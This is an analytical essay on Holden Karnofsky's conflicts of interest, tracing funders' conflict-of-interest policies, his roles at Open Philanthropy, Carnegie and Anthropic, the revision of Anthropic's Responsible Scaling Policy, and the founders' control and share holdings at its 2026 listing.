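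The legal team then reviews what she has disclosed, consulting the leadership and sometimes her. It draws up a list of "material conflicts" that she has to act on. It considers the intensity of each conflict, the risk of bias or apparent unfairness, and whether someone else could reasonably review the grant. A husband in a senior post would surely count as an intense conflict. But in a small field she may be the only person at the funder who understands the charity's research, which could lead the legal team to choose a milder remedy. Outsiders don't see the list or the reasoning, and Open Philanthropy doesn't describe a separate process for the chief executive's conflicts.

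She might only have to tell the other people who approve the grant, and could then investigate it herself. Open Philanthropy could also bring in an independent reviewer, or require her to recuse herself from the investigation altogether. It does not commit to recusal for any relationship, including marriage. If the published write-up names her as the investigator, readers can infer that she did not recuse herself. If it names a colleague, she may have recused herself, but readers cannot tell whether she also stayed out of the conversations. If it names no investigator, as with the OpenAI grant, readers cannot tell from it who investigated the grant.

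When the investigation begins, and again if the grant comes up for renewal, she must make sure that her manager and the other approvers know about the conflict and the remedy. This is a sensible routine, since she will know when her husband's charity applies. But it is a weak safeguard against someone who would rather not disclose a conflict, unless the approvers can also consult the lawyers' list. Outsiders can see at most the resulting grant. Coefficient Giving, as the organisation is now called, publishes many of its grants but withholds some where publication could create safety risks.

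The couple's finances are a separate problem. Open Philanthropy bans staff from trading shares in companies on a restricted list and from trading on confidential information. It does not state in the summary whether the ban covers spouses. Even if it does, a trading ban would not stop a couple from keeping shares that one of them had received as pay.

This procedure is reasonable as written, because it covers friends and mentors, whom a rule about money would miss, and someone other than the investigator chooses the remedy. But an outsider could not tell whether Open Philanthropy applied it strictly in a given year or resolved every conflict with a quick note to the approvers.

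### The Long-Term Future Fund's draft policy

The Long-Term Future Fund is a much smaller funder in the effective altruism community. In 2020 its part-time managers voted on grants and expected to know many of the recipients. That February, Habryka, one of the managers, posted draft rules that required recusal for a current romantic relationship with an applicant, one that had ended less than a year earlier, or a close family tie. Managers with lesser ties, such as a shared house, could still vote, but the fund would publish the tie if it made the grant. Under these rules, Karnofsky's sharing a house with two OpenAI employees would have required disclosure but not recusal.

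The draft was less strict when a manager's partner merely worked for the applicant, as in the spouse example. The fund would publish the fact but not require recusal. Read literally, this rule would also apply to the research director, unless the fund treated him as the applicant. But a broader draft policy from the Centre for Effective Altruism, which then ran the fund, barred managers from proposing a grant to an organisation that employed their partner or a close relative, and required them to stay out of the decision. They could still answer colleagues' questions neutrally or argue against the grant.

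Several commenters thought the draft required recusal too rarely. One wanted it for close friends and active collaborators as well. Ozzie Gooen asked why a fund with several managers could not have one person deal with an applicant and another decide. Habryka answered that usually only one or two managers knew enough to assess a project, and that they were also the most likely to have a conflict. He said the full committee could not realistically spend more than an hour on each grant. If the only expert withdrew, the others would have to either pass up a good project or take the expert's word for it, in which case their votes would only appear independent.

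Larks replied that the policy had achieved nothing if the conflicted person in effect still made the decision, and that the other managers should research the application themselves. Jonas Vollmer suggested that someone with a conflict could give up their vote and still supply information, which would also make the others examine the grant more carefully. But Habryka had usually seen people who recused themselves stop making the case for a grant, which then became much less likely to go ahead.

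This is a real burden, and it may be decisive for a handful of part-time volunteers or contractors, but it is a much weaker excuse for an organisation with a full-time staff and billions of dollars behind it. Paying a second reviewer costs little compared with a grant worth millions, even if the reviewer needs weeks to learn the subject.

An anonymous commenter raised a separate objection to the plan to publish past relationships, warning that it could deter applicants and pressure people to reveal things they would later regret. Habryka had suggested, as a guideline, counting relationships that involved more than three dates or lasted longer than two weeks. Another commenter singled out the two-week threshold as a bad idea. Managers could avoid publication by recusing themselves, because the fund would generally keep recusals private. One reader proposed giving applicants the same option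 by letting them ask for a particular manager to step aside, so that those who valued their privacy would have a reason to choose recusal.

Others worried that explicit references to sex and drugs would put off conservative donors. Habryka defended the detail, saying that romantic relationships had led to more than half of the most concrete abuses of power Habryka had seen arise from conflicts of interest, and that the general policies in force had done essentially nothing about them. This is one person's experience, which outsiders cannot check. If it is typical, a policy should name romantic relationships explicitly, though the funder need not publish each one.

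Hamish Hobbs suggested a compromise that resembles Open Philanthropy's procedure. Managers would tell a third party inside the organisation about any tie that a reasonable person might believe had influenced a decision. The third party would choose a remedy and keep a formal record, which would stay confidential unless somebody raised a concern. Open Philanthropy's internal lists could serve the same purpose, but only if someone independent of its leadership had the right to inspect them.

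EA Funds, the organisation's grantmaking arm, later favoured recusal over public disclosure. Kaufman noted that it shared a trial policy in January 2022. By default, managers with a conflict would leave both the discussion and the vote, but they did not have to disclose anything publicly. If nobody else suitable could assess a grant, EA Funds preferred an evaluation by someone with a conflict to none.

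Marriages and other romantic relationships were the least controversial conflicts of interest. Wise (2023), in *COI policies for grantmakers*, quoted the rules of one very permissive programme, which let people propose grants to their friends and even to themselves but treated grants to romantic partners as the main conflict that closer screening could not overcome. Wise also suggested that grantmakers should be able to declare a conflict without describing it, and that funders should ideally publish their policies so that applicants can notice when someone breaks them. Open Philanthropy is unusual in deciding case by case even when the conflict involves a spouse.

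### What Coefficient Giving changed

The procedure has stayed largely the same since Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Under its *Conflict of Interest Policy* as of June 2026, investigators still list their relationships and update the list yearly, and possible remedies still range from informing the approvers to recusal.

Some of the wording is softer. The legal team now "recommends mitigation measures", and the new text omits the list of material conflicts and all the examples of conflicts, including that of a spouse at a grantee. This may be simple editing, because Coefficient Giving still refers to the "steps required" and to making investigators recuse themselves. It also left a mention of the "OP team" in the section on gifts, which does not suggest a thorough rewrite. The new text is arguably broader in one respect, because it defines grant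 investigators as everyone who investigates or recommends grants. Read literally, that includes senior staff who recommend grants without investigating them.

The most substantial addition is that Coefficient Giving now generally discourages staff from serving on the boards of nonprofits, especially grantees, because directors owe the organisation loyalty and confidentiality that can conflict with their job at the funder. It suggests that staff attend as observers or give detailed feedback instead. It allows exceptions under certain conditions, and a deal like the one with OpenAI would now need one.

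Coefficient Giving does not appear to have resumed publishing relationships by default. Unless it makes an exception, outsiders learn of a tie between its staff and a grantee only if the people involved mention it or a journalist reports it.

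## Holden Karnofsky at Open Philanthropy and Carnegie after Anthropic was founded, 2021–2024

From 2021 to 2024, Karnofsky moved in stages from overseeing AI grants to advising on the rules AI companies should follow. He disclosed his marriage in posts, in interviews and, by his own account, at the start of meetings. He often added detail when critics pressed him. But in the four posts announcing changes to his job, he never named a grant, or a type of grant, from which he had recused himself.

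| From | Position | Authority over AI grants | Limits he stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2021 | Co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy | Oversaw all of them | None in the announcement |
| March 2023 | On leave | Alexander Berger ran the organisation alone | Might only advise on safety standards, without formal powers |
| July 2023 | Director of AI strategy | By April 2024, no "significant involvement" | None in the announcement |
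| April 2024 | Visiting scholar at Carnegie; still on Open Philanthropy's board | None at Carnegie; helped oversee the chief executive as a board member | No authority over grants in the Carnegie job |

### Co-chief executive

When the Amodeis started Anthropic in early 2021, Karnofsky was Open Philanthropy's only chief executive. That summer he began to share the job with Berger, another co-founder. Karnofsky wrote in *Open Philanthropy’s New Co-CEO* that both men would report directly to the board. Berger would oversee grants for global health, scientific research, farm animal welfare and criminal justice reform. Karnofsky would keep pandemics, AI risk and recruiting more people to work on the long-run future.

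Karnofsky therefore remained in charge of the half of Open Philanthropy to which his wife's company was relevant. He said this was because he and the new co-chief executive already divided the work this way, which was true and sensible. But his co-chief executive did not depend on him for pay or promotion, and could have taken over any decision that affected AI labs. Karnofsky mentioned neither such an arrangement nor his marriage, though the two men may have agreed something privately.

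Open Philanthropy does not appear to have made a grant to Anthropic, which raised its money from investors, including Moskovitz. The marriage was more likely to matter for grants to the organisations around the company. In 2022, Open Philanthropy recommended about $1.5 million for Christiano's Alignment Research Center. A team there, ARC Evals, tested early versions of Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-4 and later became METR. Karnofsky was responsible for the programme that funded this evaluator of his wife's company's models. The center was an obvious choice for a funder worried about AI. Someone else may have handled the grant from start to finish, but neither Karnofsky nor Open Philanthropy published anything that would let an outsider check.

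Open Philanthropy and Anthropic were also connected through Luke Muehlhauser. While Karnofsky oversaw Open Philanthropy's AI programme, Muehlhauser worked there on AI policy and sat on the board of Anthropic, which Karnofsky's wife and brother-in-law ran. In May 2024, Anthropic announced that Muehlhauser was stepping down to focus on his work at Open Philanthropy. He reportedly saw a conflict between the board seat and Open Philanthropy's policy advocacy.

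### The leave of absence and the 80% pledge

In February 2023 Karnofsky announced that he would take about three months off, perhaps longer, to work directly on AI safety. He wanted to start with safety standards, meaning documented expectations that labs would not build or release systems that put the world at too much risk. Companies would at first impose the standards on themselves, and governments might enforce them later.

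In *Taking a leave of absence from Open Philanthropy*, Karnofsky (2023) wrote that he thought transformative AI might arrive within the decade, and that he preferred helping to build several organisations to running one indefinitely. Since 2018, he, Berger, Moskovitz and Tuna had been discussing how Open Philanthropy could run without him. Anthropic did not exist then, so his marriage, which the announcement did not mention, probably did not start the discussion.

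A commenter called Ofer brought it up the next morning. Karnofsky had recently disclosed on his blog, Cold Takes, that his wife owned equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI. Ofer pointed out that Open Philanthropy had stopped publishing relationship disclosures under his leadership, and asked how he would handle conflicts of interest. Ofer worried that companies could easily end up with self-regulation designed mostly to look helpful and so keep governments from intervening. Ofer thought a conflict of interest would make this more likely, mainly through bias and self-deception. Another commenter asked how much of the equity was legally pledged to charity.

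Karnofsky answered both on 22 March. His wife had pledged to donate 80% of her Anthropic equity, but the pledge was not legally binding. She had pledged none of her OpenAI equity. She might pledge more if there were a "tangible compelling reason". He promised to be highly transparent, and said that he regularly opened meetings by disclosing the conflict if he wasn't sure the other person knew about it. He might only advise on standards, without formal powers, or decide that the conflict ruled out working on them at all. Until then he was giving "non-authoritative advice", which seemed appropriate to him.

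Karnofsky did not commit to any of these possibilities, which concerned only his work on standards. Ofer had asked about transparency in the context of Open Philanthropy's grants, and Karnofsky gave no answer about those.

Karnofsky argued in his defence that much of the advice on safety standards would come from employees of AI companies, who had a more direct conflict of interest than he did and whom nobody could sensibly exclude. The comparison is fair up to a point, but everyone knows whom those employees work for and can discount their advice accordingly. Karnofsky was on leave from the largest funder in the field and might return. Many of the people he would be advising depended on its money or hoped to receive it, so they had more reason to agree with him than with someone from a lab.

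The pledge reduces the couple's financial interest in Anthropic but does not eliminate it. Suppose, for illustration, that the Anthropic equity were worth $1 billion. If Daniela Amodei kept her promise, the couple would have $200 million left. At $10 billion, they would have $2 billion. Because she pledged a proportion rather than everything above a fixed sum, the household still gains whenever the company's value rises, though only a fifth as much as it would without the pledge. The pledge did not cover her OpenAI equity.

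The pledged 80% also gives Karnofsky an interest in Anthropic's success, since donors choose where their money goes and care about what it achieves. He has spent his career trying to make donations do as much good as possible, which gives him an unusually strong reason to want a large sum to give away. The motive is admirable, but it biases his judgement in Anthropic's favour, as greed would.

The couple's equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI slightly reduces their financial reason to prefer Anthropic. It also increases their exposure to anything that would hurt both companies, such as a pause in AI development.

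### What readers learned in 2023

In June 2023, while still on leave, Karnofsky published *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*. Its four parts were alignment research, standards and monitoring, a successful but careful AI lab, and information security. Anthropic presents itself as such a lab, so he opened that part with a disclosure. In its first version, he wrote that his wife was Anthropic's co-founder and president, and asked readers not to draw conclusions from this about his opinions of particular labs. He did not mention her equity.

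A commenter called Sol3:2 found this amazing and asked how much of Anthropic the family owned. Another thought Karnofsky was claiming he could judge labs neutrally. Karnofsky apologised for giving that impression. He said he had wanted to stop people from inferring, for example, that he agreed with Anthropic on some issue because he was married to its president, an inference he said had been wrong more than once. He had not meant to deny that the conflict affected his views. He then edited the post to state that she owned significant equity in both companies.

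He would not give the amount because he thought readers did not need it. Sol3:2 strongly disagreed. One or two billion dollars might not sway someone who already helped direct larger sums, but tens of billions could pay for an entire elite movement in several countries, which would give the family power even if they gave all the money away.

Sol3:2 was right that the scale matters, and "significant" could mean very different amounts. An exact figure would have gone out of date quickly, and disclosing it was partly up to Karnofsky's wife and Anthropic. But a rough range would have answered most of the question.

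That summer he also gave a long interview to 80,000 Hours, a career advice charity that produces a podcast. He reminded listeners of the marriage before arguing that a careful lab at the frontier could fund safety research, influence regulation and use the first very powerful systems to make later ones safer. He added that such a company could also do a lot of harm, and that his view was "not a ringing endorsement". The charity disclosed that it had a conflict of interest too, because Open Philanthropy was its largest funder. It also said that the marriage gave Karnofsky a close view of events in AI.

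Karnofsky returned from leave at the end of July 2023 with a new title. In *Alexander Berger is Now Sole CEO of Open Philanthropy*, Karnofsky (2023) wrote that he would be director of AI strategy and work exclusively on AI, but he did not say whether he would still recommend or approve grants. That autumn, a reader told him that he had a huge amount of clout over where hundreds of millions of dollars for AI safety would go. This was a natural assumption given his title and employer, and a grantee who wanted to stay on good terms with the funder would have made it too. In April 2024, he stated that his work no longer involved "significant involvement in grantmaking", but he did not say when this had changed or what involvement remained.

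### His part in responsible scaling policies

Karnofsky's main project in 2023 was a kind of safety standard called a responsible scaling policy. ARC Evals, now called METR, set out the idea that September in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). Under such a policy, a lab specifies how capable its models can become before its current protections are no longer enough, and keeps testing for those capabilities. If a model reaches the limit before better protections are ready, the lab pauses.

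In one example, a developer whose model could help someone make a biological weapon would have to keep users from getting that help and secure the model against theft. If the developer could not block that help, it would have to keep the model out of use, even inside the company. If it could not prevent theft, it would have to hold off developing more models with the same ability.

ARC Evals credited Christiano with much of the intellectual content and design, and thanked Karnofsky and Chris Painter for help with "framing and language". Karnofsky seems to have done more to promote the idea than to invent it. In October he wrote that he had spent much of the previous few months trying to get labs to adopt such policies. Anthropic had published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first from any lab, a week before ARC Evals published its text. Karnofsky was therefore helping an evaluator present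 and spread a kind of rule his wife's company had just adopted. ARC Evals did not mention the marriage where it thanked him, though METR's biography of him did.

The framing was soon in dispute. A month after publication, ARC Evals revised its text because some readers worried that it would seem to offer these policies as a good substitute for regulation or an immediate pause. The revised text described them as a first step that labs could take themselves. Who wrote the original wording is not public.

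The proposal also allowed a lab to continue past its own limits if it believed that competitors were creating unacceptable risks and it had exhausted other ways of stopping them, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The lab would have to tell its employees, its board and governments that it was doing so and that its work was no longer safe. A lab afraid of falling behind would welcome this clause, but there is a reasonable argument for it, because a rule that stops only the cautious companies leaves AI development to the others.

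Karnofsky opened *We're Not Ready* (2023) by disclosing the marriage and the financial interest in both labs, then gave his own opinion of pauses. He put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI, or something about as bad, at 10% to 90% if developers built sufficiently advanced AI soon and on roughly the current path. He wrote that if everyone shared his views, governments would enforce a worldwide pause on general improvements to AI and on building more of the most useful hardware. He thought a series of such pauses, with small steps forward in between, could plausibly last decades.

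He was less sure about the pauses that campaigners could realistically get. He thought a limit on the size of training runs, passed by the US Congress with broad public support, would probably be good, but a badly enforced executive order that the next president might cancel would be bad. He liked responsible scaling policies as a compromise, because people who thought the dangers were remote could still agree to pause if tests revealed them. But he insisted that the policies were not enough without regulation, which he thought should almost certainly end up stricter than the companies' own rules.

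One reader who agreed with the first half of the post asked how far the conflict of interest explained the second half. The conflict need not explain any of it, since ARC Evals made the same argument about broad appeal, and someone who owns no shares could hold it too. But the compromise was also far less burdensome for Anthropic than the pause Karnofsky said he would choose. Nobody, probably including him, can be certain that he would have found the compromise as attractive if his wife had worked elsewhere.

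### Carnegie and the seat he kept

On 29 April 2024 Karnofsky left his job at Open Philanthropy for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* he wrote that he no longer did much grantmaking but people might think he did. He wanted to get away from the power that comes with philanthropy. He also thought Open Philanthropy would benefit from less ambiguity about his role in its funding decisions, especially given his marriage. This was the first of his four announcements to connect a change of job with his conflict of interest.

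Open Philanthropy's announcement, *Holden Karnofsky is Leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment* (Berger, 2024), thanked him warmly, listed what he had built and described his new research. It did not mention his marriage or the confusion about his role, the only parts of the story that concerned the funder's independence.

At Carnegie he planned to study which AI capabilities might lead to a global catastrophe, how to detect them early and what protections they would require. According to a profile at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, his writing there covered the principles behind voluntary commitments such as Anthropic's policy. He liked the think tank partly because it was well outside his usual network. Carnegie is now closer to that network because its president, Tino Cuéllar, later joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, according to Blockchain.News' *Anthropic Taps Former California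 Supreme Court Justice for AI Oversight Board*. Nothing suggests that Karnofsky's time at Carnegie played a part in the appointment.

He also stayed on Open Philanthropy's board, "at least for the time being", which undid some of the clarity he was hoping for. As co-chief executive he had reported to that board, and now he helped to supervise the man who ran the grantmaking. Boards of this kind rarely decide individual grants, but they usually appoint the chief executive and approve the strategy. Karnofsky did not say whether he would recuse himself when the board discussed AI.

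Neither Karnofsky nor Open Philanthropy seems to have announced when he left its board. In notes on his old posts, Coefficient Giving says he left Open Philanthropy in April 2024, which fits when he left his job there but not when he left the board. He went to work for Anthropic in January 2025. If he was still on the board then, an employee of an AI lab was helping to oversee the largest funder of AI safety work.

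### Why his wife did not sell

Commenter Adam Scholl replied to the Carnegie announcement within hours. He found the conflict of interest more alarming in someone who would influence national policy. He guessed that Karnofsky might be among the ten people in the world who would personally lose the most money if AI development paused, and asked whether Karnofsky was doing anything about it, such as converting equity into cash.

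Two weeks later, Karnofsky responded that his wife did not currently plan to divest "the full amount" of her equity, and he gave three reasons. He didn't say whether she might sell part of it.

The first was that the decision was hers. That deserves respect, and he could not have sold her shares on his own. But under California's marital property rules, the shares may well have belonged to both of them, and even if she wouldn't sell, he was free to choose work that kept him away from decisions affecting their value.

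His second reason was that the equity carried important voting rights, so selling or donating all of it could affect how Anthropic was governed. This concern is serious because the company may become less careful if a founder who cares about safety sells to an investor who doesn't, and the public would then gain little from the founder's husband being a more impartial adviser. But the votes can be separated from the money to some extent. For instance, Daniela Amodei could have made a legally binding promise to give away the proceeds of any future sale while keeping the shares and their votes. The voting rights also gave Karnofsky's household a say in the company whose rules he was helping to shape, which is an interest in itself.

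Finally, he argued that selling the equity would make little difference to his real or perceived conflict of interest, because he could not claim to be impartial while married to the president of an AI company. He was right about loyalty, information and career prospects, which selling shares does not affect.

The argument fails on wealth. Even without the equity, a pause would have been a serious setback to his wife's career and a disappointment to both of them, but the equity meant that it might also have cost them a fortune. A remedy that dealt with this large source of bias would have been worth having even if it left three others. It would also have spared outsiders from guessing at the size of the shareholding.

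### Would his proposals have raised the value of the equity?

Karnofsky also argued that almost everything he advocated would lower the equity's expected value, if it had any effect. He had said publicly that he would pause AI development if it were up to him, and he persistently tried to make sure the people he dealt with knew this, though he did not expect everyone to find it reassuring.

Much of it is plausible. Security and testing cost money, and a lab that promises to pause could lose its lead. When someone with a financial interest in two labs calls for regulation stricter than labs would choose, he is arguing against that interest, which makes him more believable on the point.

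Whether a proposal is bad for the equity, however, depends on the alternative. Responsible scaling policies probably burdened Anthropic more than having no rules, but less than an immediate pause would have. If Ofer was right that self-regulation can keep governments from intervening, the policies could even have increased Anthropic's value while appearing to restrain the company.

In his playbook, Karnofsky had described other ways standards might help the labs that adopted them. Once several top labs had signed up, he expected those that refused to have worse reputations and more trouble attracting talent and customers. If governments later regulated AI, he expected them to copy existing frameworks and hire the people who had worked on them. A company that adopts a standard first and helps shape it stands to gain in both cases. Karnofsky was describing how standards could spread and reduce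 risk, and he may have thought the costs to Anthropic would be larger than these gains. But his forecast makes it hard to be confident that the net effect on Anthropic was negative.

His support for a pause is limited as evidence in the same way. In *We're Not Ready* he wrote that he had no settled view on whether he should prioritise advocating any particular policy, and he worried that people would mistake this for opposition. He openly endorsed the measure that would have hurt the equity most, but spent his working time on one that would have hurt it much less. A person with no conflict could have made the same choice because the second measure was achievable. But a conflict of interest would most likely affect this kind of judgement about what is achievable, where the evidence is thin and either answer is defensible.

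As a rough guide to his writing in these years, Karnofsky's interest gives no reason to doubt his calls for more restraint than the labs wanted, but when he advised settling for less than he thought the danger warranted, readers had good reason to look for the same advice from someone without a stake.

### Is advising on policy worse than making grants?

Karnofsky replied to Scholl, in part, that his Carnegie job gave him no authority over grants or other significant resources, apart from his own time and his ability to analyse and argue.

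Karnofsky's move to Carnegie was an improvement in one respect, because any bias became easier to challenge. A grantmaker's bias can stay hidden in the grants he doesn't make, but anyone can criticize a published policy argument, and governments can reject it.

Scholl had the stronger argument about the stakes, because a biased grant decision affects one organisation, whereas a biased rule can affect every lab and everyone who relies on the rule for protection. Recusal is also much harder for an adviser. A funder can pass the one grant that involves his wife's company to a colleague, but almost any serious proposal for regulating advanced AI affects Anthropic, so Karnofsky would have had to recuse himself from the whole subject. Some policy advice is also private. He said he disclosed the conflict in meetings, but outsiders can't check what he recommended there or how much the officials discounted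 it.

The think tank's name may have made this harder. Readers are on guard when they see that a paper comes from an AI company, but they expect independence from Carnegie, so they have to find the disclosure and remember it. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* in 2025, Karnofsky said that much of what nonprofits have to offer is their neutrality, and that people would not see him as neutral, "and rightly so". He gave this as a reason for working at Anthropic, but it was equally true during his months at Carnegie.

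## Karnofsky's move to Anthropic and three relatives at one company, 2025–2026

In January 2025, Karnofsky joined Anthropic, which his wife and brother-in-law ran. The company did not announce the hire. Mathews and Goldman reported it in mid-February, after Karnofsky had added the job to his LinkedIn profile, and a company spokesperson confirmed it. His title, "member of technical staff", was little indication of his influence, because AI labs give it to both new engineers and very senior researchers. The spokesperson said he was working on the Responsible Scaling Policy and on other safety planning for highly advanced AI. He reported to Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and co-founder.

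Anthropic would have been wise to announce the hire, though it had no legal duty to and companies rarely announce new employees below the top ranks. The policy is Anthropic's main public statement of how it will keep its models safe, and people deciding how far to trust the policy would want to know that the president's husband was working on it.

Karnofsky's job at Anthropic made his position clearer than it had been at Carnegie, because anyone who knows he works there can now discount his advice accordingly.

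### What the reporting line separates

Because Kaplan manages Karnofsky, Daniela Amodei does not have to judge her husband's performance, and a colleague with a complaint about him can take it to someone outside the family. Kaplan is also in an unusually good position to be frank, because he owns about as much of Anthropic as either Amodei does and belongs to the same small group of founders who control most of the votes. At Open Philanthropy, by contrast, the staff who might have objected to Karnofsky's conflicts of interest mostly worked for him.

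But Kaplan is an executive at a company whose chief executive is Karnofsky's brother-in-law, and Karnofsky's wife chairs its board. The arrangement keeps the family out of one level of management but not out of the levels above it.

It does even less for more junior colleagues. A researcher who thinks the policy is too weak has to argue with the president's husband, and may wonder whether he will tell her about it. Nothing suggests that the couple or Dario Amodei has ever held such a disagreement against anyone. But the researcher has to decide whether to speak up without knowing how they will react.

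The family also has a formal role in applying the policy. *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) explains that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with a model. Kaplan became Responsible Scaling Officer in October 2024. If he still holds that post, the two people who apply the rules Karnofsky helps write are Karnofsky’s manager and his brother-in-law.

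The policy requires more approvals when Anthropic wants to proceed mainly because other companies' systems already create similar risks, so that its own model adds relatively little. Both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must then explicitly approve the risk report. This safeguard is valuable because it brings in trustees with no financial stake when the company has the most tempting excuse to proceed.

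### Karnofsky and the promise to pause

Anthropic published the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Earlier versions had committed the company to pause training or hold back models if its safeguards fell behind, although they left room for revision if competitors ignored such limits. The new version dropped these unilateral commitments. Anthropic kept a narrower commitment to delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also promised regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals.

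In a personal post on the day of publication, Karnofsky wrote that he had led the work on the new policy, and he accepted significant responsibility for it. He also wrote that he had pushed for the change for about a year, so he must have started soon after he arrived.

He thought the old policy had worked well when it set a demanding target that the company could reach. For example, it had pushed Anthropic to make it much harder for users to trick Claude into helping with weapons. The requirements for far more capable models worked less well, because a single company might be unable to meet some of them, such as protection against the most capable government hackers, on any realistic schedule. A lab that has promised to stop unless it meets an impossible requirement has a strong incentive to conclude that its model is not so dangerous, or that its existing safeguards are good enough. Its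 safety staff may then spend their time defending that conclusion instead of reducing risk.

Kaplan gave Time magazine a blunter reason, saying he did not think it would help anyone if Anthropic stopped training models while its competitors raced ahead.

Karnofsky's views had been moving in this direction before Anthropic hired him. ARC Evals' 2023 proposal, which he helped word, already let a lab exceed its own limits because of dangerous competitors, but only as a last resort. In the third version of its policy, Anthropic made competitors' behaviour central to whether it would stop at all.

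Chris Painter of METR, whom ARC Evals had thanked alongside Karnofsky in 2023, found the change understandable but warned that without firm thresholds, the danger could grow gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm. Other critics complained that Anthropic had used its promise to win recruits and goodwill, then dropped it as keeping it was becoming a burden. Karnofsky conceded part of this. He wrote that people could easily have thought the policy firmly bound the company, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

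The critics are right that a promise is worth little if the company can withdraw it just before keeping it becomes hard. Karnofsky's point about incentives is also good, but it is an argument against badly chosen thresholds. Anthropic could have replaced them with thresholds it was able to meet and kept the commitment to stop.

His family's financial interest matters more here than it did in his earlier work. In 2024 he defended himself by saying that almost everything he advocated would lower the value of his wife's equity. That defence does not apply to this change, because a company that has not promised to stop is less likely to stop, and most investors would pay more for its shares. Kaplan, who is not related to the Amodeis, reached the same conclusion. This is only weak evidence that the marriage did not decide the matter, since Kaplan has a stake of about the same size.

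Under the policy's rules, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Karnofsky therefore led the work on a change that needed his brother-in-law's support and the approval of a board on which both Amodei siblings sat. Anthropic does not appear to have said whether either of them recused themselves. A chief executive could not sensibly recuse himself from the company's main safety policy, but Daniela Amodei could have left the vote to the other directors.

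### How the founders and the trust share control

Outsiders got their first detailed look at who controls Anthropic as the company prepared to list on the stock market. According to its registration statement, filed on 26 October 2026, Anthropic has five classes of common stock, three of which carry votes but no claim on profits.

| Class | Holders | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Investors, including the public | One per share | Yes |
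| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Generally elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| F | A company formed by seven co-founders | 50.1% of the total on general matters, including the election of the other directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

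Anthropic has only one Class F share, which lets the founders win any general shareholder vote on which they agree, even if every other shareholder opposes them. They can also choose the directors whom the trust does not elect. Anthropic is therefore a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, which do not require such companies to have a majority of independent directors.

The Amodeis are two of the seven members of the founders' company. If each member has one vote and a majority decides, the siblings need two of the others to join them, so the family does not control the 50.1%, which belongs to a group of old colleagues. Still, two members who trust each other completely already have half the four votes they need, and the other five joined a company where one sibling is chief executive and the other is president.

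Dina (2026) reported in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* that the filing leaves Benjamin Mann out of the voting group, although he has been at Anthropic since its founding. Anthropic told Dina it was still fair to call him a co-founder. With Mann included, the siblings would have been two of eight members instead of two of seven.

The trust is the main counterweight. If it elects a majority of the board, the directors it has chosen could dismiss Dario Amodei against the wishes of his sister and the other founders. But *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concluded that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them, and that the trust will run the company only once enough founders have left. In a serious dispute, the trustees would therefore have to worry about the staff, whose savings depend heavily on Anthropic's share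 price. Karnofsky's single vote as an employee would hardly count, but colleagues would probably pay attention to his opinion.

Mowshowitz also thought the trust looked like a competent governance body but not one built around AI safety. If he is right, the trustees might find it easier to spot the family treating shareholders or staff unfairly than to spot a weak argument in a risk report that Karnofsky's policy required.

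Few outsiders could enforce the trust agreement. Sharma explains that a shareholder or group must hold at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year before suing, and keep them until the case ends. At Anthropic's size, that stake is probably worth tens of billions of dollars. The only others who can enforce the agreement are the voting trustees, Anthropic and the holder of the Class F share. The siblings run Anthropic and belong to the group that holds the Class F share. If the trustees were passive, the people able to object would mostly be those the trust is supposed to supervise.

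Daniela Amodei chairs the board, and the chief executive is her brother. This looks odd because boards appoint and sometimes dismiss chief executives. Oversight is no weaker than at the many American companies where the chief executive also chairs the board. Outsiders may still see two names and wrongly assume that the chair supervises the chief executive at arm's length.

### What the stakes are worth

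Anthropic (2026) priced its shares at $83 on 18 November. That valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). Two years earlier, Karnofsky's readers could not learn even roughly what his wife's equity was worth. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, compiled each founder's holding as of 30 September from the filing. At the offering price, each holding is worth about $20 billion.

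| Co-founder | Post | Shares (millions) | Value at $83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom Brown | Chief compute officer | 244.2 | $20.3 billion |
| Chris Olah | Leads interpretability research | 242.9 | $20.2 billion |
| Jared Kaplan | Chief science officer | 242.4 | $20.1 billion |
| Jack Clark | Leads the Anthropic Institute | 242.3 | $20.1 billion |
| Daniela Amodei | President and board chair | 241.4 | $20.0 billion |
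| Dario Amodei | Chief executive | 240.6 | $20.0 billion |
| Sam McCandlish | Chief architect | 231.8 | $19.2 billion |

These values are slightly too high, because about 1% of each holding consists of options and stock units, and the founders have to pay to exercise the options. All seven were also listed as sellers in the offering, but existing shareholders sold only 23.6 million shares in total. Even if all of those came from the founders, they sold less than 2% of their combined holding. When the offering closed on 20 November, Anthropic (2026) reported total sales of 1.127 billion shares, almost all of them newly issued.

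Daniela Amodei had pledged to donate 80% of her Anthropic equity. If she does, the couple would give away about $16 billion and keep about $4 billion. A 10% fall in the share price would leave them with about $400 million less for themselves and $1.6 billion less to donate. The commenter Sol3:2 thinks a stake worth tens of billions would give the family political power even if they gave all of it away, and their whole stake is now close to that size.

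According to Lichtenberg, her total includes about 264,500 options and stock units that belong to her husband. At $83 each, these would be worth at most $22 million before the cost of exercising the options, or roughly a thousandth of the couple's holding. Joining Anthropic therefore barely changed Karnofsky's financial interest in the company, though it gave him more influence over the company's value.

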